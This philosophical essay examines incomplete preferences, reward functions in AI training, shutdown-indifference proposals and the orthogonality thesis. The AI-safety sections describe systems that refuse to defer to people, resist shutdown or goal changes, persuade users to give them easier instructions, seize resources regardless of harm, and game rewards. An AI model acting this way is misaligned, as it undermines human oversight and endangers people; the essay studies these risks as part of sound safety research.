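A resident who accepts the site without payment but refuses it with payment may still have complete preferences, because she can rank the unpaid site first, no site second and the paid site last. But she violates the assumption that extra money makes an option better. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's bonus depends on that assumption, as does the small improvement argument about music and law. The assumption is safe for lotteries and probably for salaries. But if someone has no preference between two ways of helping a friend, and still doesn't prefer the first when it comes with $50, the reason may be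 that the payment made that option worse. The bonus test is therefore least reliable for the kinds of goods that are central to Raz and Anderson.

### From behaviour to rationality

Inconsistent choices may be mistakes made by someone whose preferences are complete. A person with incomplete preferences may also choose with perfect consistency if she settles on one way of evaluating her options. Yet Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often conclude that people who choose differently on repeated occasions lack stable, complete and transitive preferences.

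Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets whose payoffs depended on chance. Only 20 made choices that fitted some utility function perfectly, but for at least two thirds, the inconsistencies amounted to wasting less than a tenth of the budget. Since participants had no way to say they couldn't rank two portfolios, neither figure shows how many had incomplete preferences.

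Even clear evidence of gaps in people's preferences would not show whether those gaps are rational. Cailloux and Destercke describe a recruiter who studies her past decisions and discovers a bias against some social group. An accurate model of her behaviour would include the bias, but she wants a model that removes it. A defender of completeness can similarly say that people who report gaps haven't finished thinking. Costa-Gomes and colleagues partly agree, describing people who defer but otherwise choose consistently as "not-yet-rational" rather than irrational.

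People might abandon the gaps in their preferences once they understand the cost. Savage, whose axioms include completeness, changed one of his own preferences after thinking about it further. An experimenter could test this by showing participants the bonus they had lost by postponing and asking whether they would postpone again. If they would, a critic could no longer dismiss their gaps as an oversight and would need an argument that such preferences are irrational, such as Gustafsson's money pump.

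## What a single reward function leaves out in AI systems

Nielsen and Rigotti let people answer "I don't know" when they couldn't rank two gambles, but the people whose judgements train AI systems usually don't have that option. A language model, a program that generates text, produces two answers to the same question, and someone has to say which is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that this method assumes there is always a best answer.

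### Where the number comes from

Developers use these comparisons to build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number. They adjust it until the answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward over time. The reward at each step is a single number, and later rewards often count for less.

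When several objectives matter, engineers often combine them into a single number, usually a weighted sum. This is called scalarisation. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes how a self-driving car chooses its path. The software scores each possible path by adding weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, keeping to the lane and energy use, then takes the path with the best score. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios. Wang notes that although the resulting weights distribute risk, nobody defends them as an ethical judgement about how to distribute it.

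### What a reward function can express

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued that maximizing a single reward could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. The program AlphaZero learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. It discovered new openings, though nobody had made that a separate goal. Silver and colleagues add that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives or an attitude to risk.

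Silver and colleagues' hypothesis is about abilities, and a system could become very capable by maximizing a number that leaves out much of what its designers care about. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is about the goals themselves. He proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues argued that a single number is insufficient for developing and aligning artificial general intelligence.

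A reward function that depends only on the current state and action can't express some simple goals. Suppose a robot visits two rooms every night and turns on a red or a blue lamp in each. We want the colours to match, but we don't mind which colour it uses. Let red earn r₁ in the first room and r₂ in the second, and let blue earn b₁ and b₂. The two matching plans earn r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂, and the two mixed plans earn r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂. Each pair of plans has the same combined total, so the matching plans can't both earn more than each of the mixed plans. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, report a general theorem of this kind from 2021. In any finite environment of the standard type, some division of plans into good and bad can't be expressed by any such reward function.

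Memory solves the robot's problem, because we can reward the robot for matching colours if its information in the second room includes the colour it chose in the first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that a reward function can't easily express keeping a promise unless the description of the present includes the promise.

A reward function cannot represent an agent that is unable to compare some options, even if the reward depends on the agent's whole history. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that a reward based only on the latest step can represent an agent's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including completeness, which requires that the agent can compare any two options. The fifth requires that adding the same step to the beginning of two histories multiplies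 the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the fifth axiom is unnecessary, but completeness is still required. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that designers who write down a reward function rule out goals that involve incomparable options.

Using a separate reward for each objective removes some of the limits of a single reward function, but not all. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a result by Miura that multi-dimensional rewards can't express every set of acceptable plans either.

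### Gaps recorded as preferences

Suppose a rater neither prefers kind answers to blunter but more accurate ones, nor the reverse, nor regards them as equally good. Forced to choose in a hundred similar cases, she picks the kind answer 55 times. A common model assumes that if one answer's reward is higher by d, the odds of picking it are eᵈ to 1. Her odds are 55 to 45, so the model gives kind answers a reward advantage of about 0.2. A rater who slightly prefers kindness and sometimes makes mistakes would produce the same data. A system that maximizes the fitted reward will give the kind answer every time.

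Benavoli and colleagues model such a rater as having two utility functions and combining them with a weight that varies from one choice to the next. She never makes a mistake, since she always picks an answer that is better on both functions when there is one. But when the functions conflict, she may choose differently on different occasions, and an observer who assumes a single utility function will treat this variation as error.

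Mistaking incomparability for error could make a system less willing to accept supervision. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a system can act immediately, do nothing, or let a person decide. If it is certain what she wants and thinks she makes errors, it gains nothing by letting her decide, because she can only agree or overrule it by mistake. In 1,000 simulated decisions, a system that used a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred to her. Such a system wouldn't defer to a perfectly rational person either, because forced comparisons make her look error-prone. If she can report that options are incomparable, neither alternative is better than deferring on every utility function, so the system may defer but isn't guaranteed to.

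Developers could let raters report gaps. Wang doubts that this would work on a large scale, because raters would have to distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, which he thinks takes expertise. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants lacked that expertise, but their "I don't know" answers still contained information that a forced choice would have discarded.

### The reasons behind a choice

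Suppose two raters both prefer a short answer that admits a mistake to a long one that hides it. One values the honesty and the other the brevity. Their choices give the reward model the same information, but they would disagree if asked to choose between a long, honest answer and a short, evasive one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without knowing people's reasons, we are unlikely to predict their preferences about new options in ways they would endorse.

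One proposal models a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several concepts, such as honesty and helpfulness. She then combines the evaluations where she can, leaving gaps where she can't, and finally chooses. A gap might arise, for example, in a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Under this proposal, a single reward is acceptable for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

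*LEMUR* (2026) preserves some of this structure. It learns a separate reward model for each objective and trains a set of policies (rules for acting) that make different trade-offs. Separate scores for honesty and brevity would make the difference between the two raters visible. But they still wouldn't capture why honesty matters more in a medical answer than in a bedtime story.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its language model Claude that explains in prose why Claude should act in certain ways. The company uses it in training. Wang says that in an earlier method, Constitutional AI, developers settle the trade-offs between principles during training, using models that still produce a single score. The same is probably true of training with the new constitution. But scoring how well an answer follows a document is different from ranking everything the document describes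 as valuable. For example, a grader could give full marks to an answer that explains why neither of two careers is better.

### Respecting, promoting and strict priority

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes systems that put norms before reward. The simplest version scores each norm violation −1, so it favors the actions with the fewest expected violations and uses reward only to break ties. If telling one lie now would save it from telling two soon afterwards, it should lie. Someone who refuses to lie out of respect for her listener doesn't make that calculation.

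Designers could have the system count only norm violations in its current act. It would then refuse to lie now, whatever the consequences, but it would not try to avoid situations in which every option breaks a norm. For example, it might make two promises when it can keep only one.

A system can also fail to respect preferences that a person hasn't formed yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about AI systems that influence people to choose particular careers because their programming ranks those careers as best. A student who hasn't formed a preference between music and law might then end up in law without having decided for herself.

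Strict priorities are also hard to express in a single reward function. Benavoli and colleagues want a system that always obeys an instruction to shut down. If obeying earns a bonus, the bonus has to exceed anything the system could gain by disobeying, and that gain grows with the number of tasks it has left. An infinite bonus doesn't work, because adding it to a good result or a bad one gives the same total. They therefore use a lexicographic ordering, which ranks obedience first and performance second. They call such preferences non-Archimedean, meaning that no number of completed tasks is worth as much as one act of obedience.

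These preferences are complete, so they do not represent gaps. Like other absolute priorities, they cause problems when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is easier to handle than a ban on killing because the instruction is clear. Even so, if a robot could slightly reduce the risk of missing the instruction by checking its receiver all day, it would have no reason to do anything else.

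A formula in *EvoIdeator* (2026) shows how a priority among criteria can easily be lost when designers reduce it to one number. The method trains a model to generate research ideas and judges them by nine criteria, five of which are supposed to take priority. If an idea meets at least four of the five, its reward is how many of the five it meets. Otherwise, its reward is how many of all nine it meets. An idea that meets all five priorities therefore scores 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four lesser criteria scores 7.

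### Weights, Pareto methods and ensembles

Pareto methods avoid choosing weights. They discard any option that is worse than another on some objective and better on none, and keep the rest.

Wang uses the allocation of donated livers as an example. Offering a liver across a wider area gives sicker patients a better chance of getting it, but lengthens transport, which can damage the organ. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for ranking patients, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. For each rule they recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how ill the recipients were. They identified the rules that were worse than others on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

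Wang argues that neither a weighted sum nor a Pareto method can identify incommensurable options. A weighted sum presupposes completeness, as any single utility function does. A Pareto method can't distinguish incommensurability from equality. Given a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges, it keeps both whether someone is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable. It also keeps both options when one is obviously better, as in Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

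He proposes an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights. The system would prefer an option only if all the models ranked it higher. He illustrates this with a choice between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose two reward models score both cities and a dull but very cheap resort.

| Destination | Cheapness | Architecture | Total with 50% weight on cheapness | Total with 60% weight on cheapness |
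|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Barcelona | 5 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Resort | 10 | 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

A Pareto method keeps all three options because the resort is the cheapest. The ensemble rules out the resort, which comes last on both weightings, but doesn't rank either city above the other. A hotel discount that raised Lisbon's cheapness score to 8.1 wouldn't change this, just as ten extra dollars didn't settle the choice between music and law.

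Wang's ensemble is a multi-utility representation that uses a limited range of weights. A Pareto method in effect requires agreement across every possible weighting, so it leaves too many pairs of options unranked, while a single weighted sum leaves none. But engineers who can't defend a weight of 55% may find it just as hard to defend limits of 50% and 60%.

People's choices could help to set the limits. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a method in which people make comparisons and designers keep every set of weights consistent with the answers. But the range of weights shrinks as people answer more questions, so disagreement within it may just mean that the designers haven't asked enough. Wang says that his ensemble is based on the assumption that there is no single correct set of weights, but the ensemble, like any set of utility functions, would look the same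 if a correct set existed and nobody knew what it was.

### Goodman's hard limit and the Parity Model

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI cannot resolve some choices. Machine learning needs an objective function that reduces success to one number, and no such number can represent two options as on a par. Goodman concludes that only people can resolve these choices, by committing themselves to an option.

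Goodman's main example is fairness. An employer who wants software to recommend job candidates fairly has more than twenty mathematical definitions of fairness to choose from, and some of the conditions behind them generally can't hold at the same time. Goodman thinks some of these definitions are on a par, so the employer has to commit to one. But conflicting definitions aren't necessarily on a par, since one may be better for hiring.

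Goodman's general argument also assumes that the number used in training ranks the options, but often it measures errors instead. Suppose developers train a program to predict whether people will prefer one career, call two careers equal or say that they can't rank them. Training minimizes a single number, the program's prediction error, but the program can still predict that people will say they can't rank music and law. It would then have identified a hard choice without committing to either career, and Goodman could still insist that the commitment has to come from a person.

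Chang's own project relies on people in this way. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, her team is building simplified systems that identify when options are on a par, in a project planned to last one year. A recruitment program, for instance, would flag a hard choice between two differently qualified candidates. The hiring committee would then say which values matter most, and its answer would help shape both the decision and the algorithm.

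Wang complains that Goodman and Chang don't engage closely with particular technologies, including language models, and that they offer no constructive proposal. The Parity Model seems to answer the second complaint. He also asks why AI should have to recognize hard choices when nobody required it of older software. His own partial answer is that AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised. He further objects that Chang's theory is about reasons, and he thinks current AI systems can't respond to reasons. This matters little if the system only has to flag a choice for someone who can respond to them.

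Wang's practical objection is harder to answer. A hiring committee can spend a week deciding between two candidates, but the driver of a self-driving car can't take over every time two paths are hard to compare. The car could choose at random. To resolve the choice as people do, it would have to revise its own objectives, and Wang warns that it might then pursue goals that conflict with ours.

### Whether language models have gaps

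A language model can describe the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona as hard and explain why. Wang replies that the model is only playing the part of someone with that choice, by predicting text. Even if we treat it as a decision-maker, he argues, no study has shown that it can identify incommensurable options, because researchers assume that it either prefers one option or is indifferent. But if nobody has tested whether language models treat some options as incommensurable, we can't conclude that they don't.

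*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, also leaves open whether language models' preferences have gaps, meaning pairs of outcomes that a model doesn't rank, even as equal. They made models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better, which suggests that larger models choose more consistently. But the models had to pick an outcome each time, so any gaps would have looked like indifference or noise.

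Researchers could use small improvements instead. Suppose a model reliably prefers a museum visit with free coffee to the visit alone, and a walk with free coffee to the walk alone, but picks about evenly between the museum and the walk, whichever comes with the coffee. A single utility for each outcome, with independent random errors, can't explain this pattern. The errors would have to be small for the coffee to decide between two versions of the same outing, but large for the coffee to have so little effect on the choice between the museum and the walk. This would be evidence of a gap in the model's choices, though it wouldn't show whether the model was weighing anything.

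### Giving systems gaps on purpose

Thornley thinks that preference gaps could make AI systems safer. As Benavoli and colleagues summarize the problem he wants to solve, a system that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. Thornley proposes training systems to have preferences only between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time. Indifference between earlier and later shutdown would not be enough, because a small improvement to either option would make the system prefer it. A gap would remain despite such an improvement, so the system would have no reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

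In 2024 Thornley and colleagues described a way to use an ordinary numerical reward to train AI systems to have no preference about when they are shut down. The system receives less reward if it keeps choosing the same length of time before shutdown, so it learns to vary its choice. Training with a single number can therefore produce behaviour that looks like a preferential gap, where the system prefers neither option even if one is slightly improved. An indifferent system might also choose at random, but a slight improvement would decide its choice, so the developers would have to check that small improvements don't change the trained system's behaviour.

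Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extend the idea to general-purpose assistants. An assistant that adds up reward across all its tasks, and whose reward depends on its current instructions, may try to persuade users to give it easier instructions. The researchers suggest giving the assistant complete preferences within each sequence of tasks but incomplete preferences between sequences. It would then try to do each task well without preferring one task to another. They say it isn't yet clear how to build such an assistant at scale, and that Thornley's training method may not work for it.

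A system with the right gaps in its preferences would still face Wentworth's objection to Petersen's rule, because once it had settled on a plan with a later shutdown, it might spend resources to delay shutdown as planned.

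## Whether pluralism about value limits an intelligent agent's ends

A system with gaps in its preferences can still be very good at getting what it does prefer. Whether pluralism limits what such a system could want is a separate question. Discussions of it usually start from the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake.

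Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent could use that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate decimals of pi or to make as many paperclips as possible. His thesis includes the words "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that strongly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that strange goals are likely.

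The orthogonality thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning what is good would not by itself change what an agent wants. But Bostrom denies that the thesis depends on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

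Pluralists make three claims that might seem to conflict with this thesis: that a rational agent's preferences can be incomplete, that some ends are not rational to hold, and that all action aims at some good.

### Paperclips and staples

An agent's preferences might have a multi-utility representation with two functions, one that counts paperclips and one that counts staples. Suppose a tonne of steel makes one load of either product. With ten tonnes, the agent can make ten loads of paperclips, ten loads of staples or some of each. For any two ways of dividing the steel, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

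Now suppose the agent can get two more tonnes of steel without giving anything up. If it was going to make p loads of paperclips and 10 − p loads of staples, it can now make p + 1 and 11 − p, which is more of both. So for every plan that doesn't use the extra steel, there is one that does and that the agent prefers. An agent that chooses a maximal plan will therefore take the steel, even though it has no view about whether paperclips matter more than staples. It would also take the steel from a bridge that people were using, because neither function depends on what happens to people.

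So incomplete preferences don't rule out arbitrary ends. They are also compatible with what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources, their own survival and the preservation of their goals.

A gap between paperclips and staples does not protect the bridge, but gaps can weaken some of these shared aims. Suppose an engineer wants to alter the agent so that it cares only about paperclips. It would then make, say, ten loads of paperclips instead of five loads each of paperclips and staples. The agent prefers neither outcome to the other, so its preferences don't commit it to resisting the engineer. They would commit it to resisting an engineer who wanted it to make only rubber bands, if it could do so without giving anything up. Thornley's proposal similarly uses gaps between earlier and later shutdown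 to remove an agent's reason to give something up to delay shutdown.

### How much steel is enough

The agent always wants more steel because both of its utility functions rise without limit. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that we cannot generalize from goals like these to almost all goals. He begins by asking what it takes for an action to promote a goal.

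One answer is that the action makes success more likely than doing nothing would. But suppose a job applicant will get the job only if he does nothing. Doing nothing then promotes his goal, though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin therefore prefers a comparison between two actions. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if and only if

Pr(G | A) > Pr(G | B)

On this account, an agent with almost any goal does better by acquiring an extreme amount of resources than by acquiring none. That is dangerous only if those are its only options, and it could usually acquire a moderate amount instead. A reason to prefer an extreme amount to a moderate one would be more worrying, but many goals provide no such reason. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. If our agent wanted only a hundred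 boxes each of paperclips and staples, it would soon have enough steel.

The chances may not be exactly equal, though. A million dollars would help if the shop were shut, and spare steel would help if some of the paperclips were faulty. Sharadin thinks any reasons of this kind are likely to be very weak. But even a weak reason can be decisive when the agent has no reason against taking the steel. An agent that also cared about the people on the bridge would have a reason not to take it, so what an agent values matters more than how many values it has.

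Power-seeking can be a concern even if not every goal leads to it. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), if agents with most final goals tend to seek something, then before deploying a system we shouldn't be extremely confident that it will be an exception.

### Irrational ends and intelligent agents

Raz and Anderson hold that wanting something doesn't make it worth pursuing. In *Reason and Value*, a review of a book of essays on Raz, Russell gives a common argument for this view. A man who wants to injure himself, and not for pleasure, as a penance, or to help anyone, seems to have no reason to do it. If so, a desire is not always a reason, and perhaps people's reasons come from what is good about the things they desire. An agent that wanted to fill the world with paperclips would then have no reason to do so, however strongly it wanted to.

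Chang is more permissive and thinks simply feeling like doing something can sometimes be a reason to do it. Russell finds this plausible for innocent desires. A person who felt like counting grains of sand might then have some reason to count them, but a desire to kill people for their steel would still provide no reason.

These views limit the ends an agent can have if it is rational in a demanding sense, but they don't yet limit the ends of intelligent agents. Bostrom illustrates the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

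Anderson's theory therefore gives us grounds to criticize the paperclip maker, but not to predict that no intelligent agent will be like it. To make that prediction, a pluralist has to show that skill at reaching ends depends on responding to what is valuable.

### Whether action aims at some good

Raz defends a version of the guise of the good, the old idea that people who act intentionally see something good in what they are doing. If this is true of all agents, no agent can pursue an end in which it sees nothing good.

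Philosophers have offered many counterexamples to the claim that people act only for what they see as good. Milton's Satan declares, "Evil, be thou my Good." In a 1991 article, Rosalind Hursthouse described a woman who gouges the eyes out of a photograph of someone she hates. People also drum their fingers or hum at a red light without seeing any point in it. A defender of the claim can say that Satan sees something good in defying God, and that absent-minded drumming isn't fully intentional. The photograph is a harder case, because the woman knows what she is doing and need not think that it does any good. An expressive theory can explain her act as an expression of hatred without supposing that she aims at anything good.

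Even if the guise of the good is true, it excludes very few ends. An agent must see some good in its end but can be mistaken about it, so an agent that believed paperclips were supremely good would satisfy the thesis. A machine with no conception of good might not count as acting intentionally in Raz's sense, but it could still dismantle the bridge.

### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

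We might expect an intelligent agent to notice that paperclips aren't worth so much trouble. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) develop this thought into an objection to a common argument that AI endangers humanity. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human abilities, is a realistic prospect and would be beyond our control. Its second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise concerns general intelligence like our own, only greater, while the second is true only of skill at reaching given goals. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

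They think general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may let the child win, or stop playing because something more important has come up. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that realizes that it can't win if someone turns it off and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why a program capable of those thoughts couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

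The program probably could have that thought, but Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that it might have no motive to act on it. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence might write the best papers in ethics and still want only paperclips. It could ask whether to change its goal, but changing it would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

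Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that a system could have moral insight without moral motivation, and ask whether a system without motivation would be dangerous at all. But the paperclip maker lacks only moral motivation. It still wants to make paperclips, and that is enough to make it dangerous.

People sometimes change their final goals after reflection, as Scrooge does when he comes to care about company more than money. Dung suggests that an AI system's final goal may be more like a person's drive to eat or breathe, which people don't revise. That comparison is not very convincing, because hunger strikers act against their hunger for ends that have nothing to do with food. He replies more convincingly that training may fix an AI system's goals independently of its reasoning, even if human goals develop differently.

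Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent has dropped the goal of making paperclips, it isn't failing to pursue anything it wants. But while it still has the goal, it can foresee that dropping it will mean fewer paperclips, which looks like a reason not to drop it. Even if nothing requires an agent to keep its goals, it doesn't follow that it will replace them with better ones, since it might start making staples instead.

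### Understanding without caring

Some philosophers think that moral knowledge brings motivation. Dung examines an argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström that combines three claims: there are objective moral truths, an intelligent agent could know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (moral internalism). Together, these claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, which is roughly the first claim, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

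Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Strict internalists can accept that a professor of ethics might give excellent advice and have no inclination to follow it. They say that when he calls something wrong, he isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong, perhaps because he means only that other people call it wrong. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

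The same reply applies to expressive norms. A system could learn that a loving son doesn't count a dull afternoon as a reason to stay away from his mother's hospital bed. It could predict which remarks would insult her and which would comfort her, and use this kind of knowledge to win the trust of whoever guards the steel. On Anderson's account, it still wouldn't love or respect anyone, because valuing a person also involves feeling, deliberating and wanting in certain ways. Her theory therefore explains what the system lacks, but doesn't show that it would be less capable as a result.

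A pluralist might object that nobody can fully understand a word like "callous" without sharing the concern behind it. Someone without that concern could memorize examples but would misapply the word in new cases. This may be partly right, but people often predict reactions they don't share. A man who doesn't enjoy puns can learn which ones will make his daughter laugh. To establish a limit on an intelligent agent's ends, the pluralist would have to show that such predictions fail often enough to spoil the agent's plans.

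### Whether skill depends on values

According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to other features depend on each other, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, removing an artificial system's sensitivity to moral considerations might damage its general problem-solving. His hypothesis would make an immoral superintelligence less likely, though he doesn't claim it would be impossible, and this lower likelihood would be enough to weaken many arguments about AI risk.

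Dung treats Railton's evidence as being about abilities rather than goals. He may draw this distinction too quickly, since being responsive to another person's pain can include being moved by it. But as he points out, critics of orthogonality need to show that an agent cannot have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without particular final goals.

Reinforcement learning provides some evidence against such a limit. Engineers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward function if the rewards aren't too rare. Some game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung acknowledges that a wide range of real-world skills might be harder to train with arbitrary rewards, and that it is less clear what counts as the final goal of a system trained in other ways. The evidence from games is therefore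 weaker for language models, which acquire many of their abilities by learning to predict text before any reinforcement learning begins.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are possible. One of his examples is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes whatever reward function its designer supplies. Nobody could build AIXI, but he argues that physically possible agents could have arbitrary goals too. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a 2023 essay, objects that we can't simply program values into an AI system. On this view, the question is whether an agent far more intelligent than von Neumann would discover, as it developed, that some things aren't worth doing. That is a fair objection to inferring what real systems will want from what we can imagine, but it doesn't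 show that such agents are impossible.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes the thesis on biological grounds. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This suggests that evolved intelligence always comes with some values, but not that they are good ones, since a wolf uses its intelligence to pursue its values as much as a sheep does. Bostrom also expects evolved creatures, even aliens, to care about things like food and injury, but thinks an artificial mind need not care about them.

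### Learning a final goal

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show that intelligence leads to ethics by asking how an agent could acquire a complex goal. (He is not the Petersen who devised Dynamic Strong Maximality.) Even "make paperclips" is too vague to program directly, because someone has to decide whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper. So the agent would have to learn its goal. But if it corrects the goal by a further standard, that standard seems to be its real goal, and without such a standard, the change is arbitrary.

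Steve Petersen suggests that the agent could use coherence as its standard, adjusting its ideas about its goal and its beliefs about the world until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. He accepts that this may not make an agent ethical, and cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who aims to maximize suffering. This Caligula could also satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.

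The argument therefore needs a further step, which starts from Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined a similar woman, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to find a way to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Steve Petersen concludes that Hortense is bad at planning, not just odd in what she wants. That is a good reply to Bostrom's use of the example, but it doesn't apply to Caligula, because what he wants doesn't change from day to day.

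An agent that plans coherently has to rely on its future selves to keep pursuing its goals. Software can copy and alter itself, so Steve Petersen sees no sharp line between an agent's future selves and its other successors. He argues that the agent will also see itself as the successor of its designers, and find no sharp line between their goals and other people's. It will then look for a goal that coheres with everyone's, and he thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just this search. He estimates a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He accepts that his argument doesn't apply to an agent with a goal simple enough to specify in advance, such as making paperclips of one exact alloy, size and shape.

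The inference from where a goal came from to whose goals matter is hard to accept. People know that natural selection shaped their desires, but most don't conclude that they should have as many children as possible. Pluralism raises another difficulty, because if some human ends are incommensurable, a search for coherence among them may not produce a single goal. The paperclip-and-staple agent acts effectively without settling how its two ends compare, so an intelligent agent may be under no pressure to resolve such conflicts.

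### Whether Anderson's norms exclude bad ends

Even if intelligence required responsiveness to value, how far this limited an agent's ends would depend on which ends the correct theory of value excludes. Anderson's test is whether people would endorse an attitude in a conversation where they treat one another as equals, exclude nobody competent and work from reasons they all accept.

These norms seem to count against racism, since a racist would have to defend his contempt to the people he despises. But a community may sincerely believe that some people aren't competent to take part, and exclude them while thinking it is following the norms. The remaining participants may also accept racist reasons. Anderson can say that the community is wrong about who is competent. That seems right, but we then need grounds for saying so from outside the community's own conversation.

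The *Hypatia* review of Anderson's book sees an advantage in this failure, because it lets her theory account for the complexity of racism. For example, a segregationist might have been fond of his black cook, given her presents at Christmas and been outraged if she sat down at his table. He would have been following shared norms about which gestures expressed affection and which expressed equality. An account of racism as a set of false beliefs would miss much of this. But if people can sustain degrading attitudes through shared norms, having shared norms doesn't guarantee good ends.

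The same problem affects the essay *After Orthogonality*, which argues that rational people align their actions with practices rather than directing them at final goals. Practices are networks of actions and standards that sustain and develop themselves. This view is closer to Anderson's account of action than to Bostrom's, and it may describe a doctor or a musician better than a list of goals would. But segregation was also a practice in this sense, with its own standards and ways of sustaining itself.

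Piper asks why Anderson, who defends many ways of valuing things, needs a single standard of rationality for all of them. Allowing several standards would make it easier to recognize outsiders' values as rational, but probably harder to exclude Caligula's. Piper's own conditions for rational values wouldn't exclude Caligula's values if his experiences explained his cruelty.

Anderson's test works better against the paperclip maker, because people who reasoned together as equals would hardly endorse an end that required their deaths. But the paperclip maker need not take part in the conversation or care about its result. The orthogonality thesis also allows for an equally skilled agent that respects people and promotes their good, and that leaves the bridge standing for both reasons. Bostrom cautions that the thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligent agent such ends would be easy,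 even if we knew how to make it intelligent.
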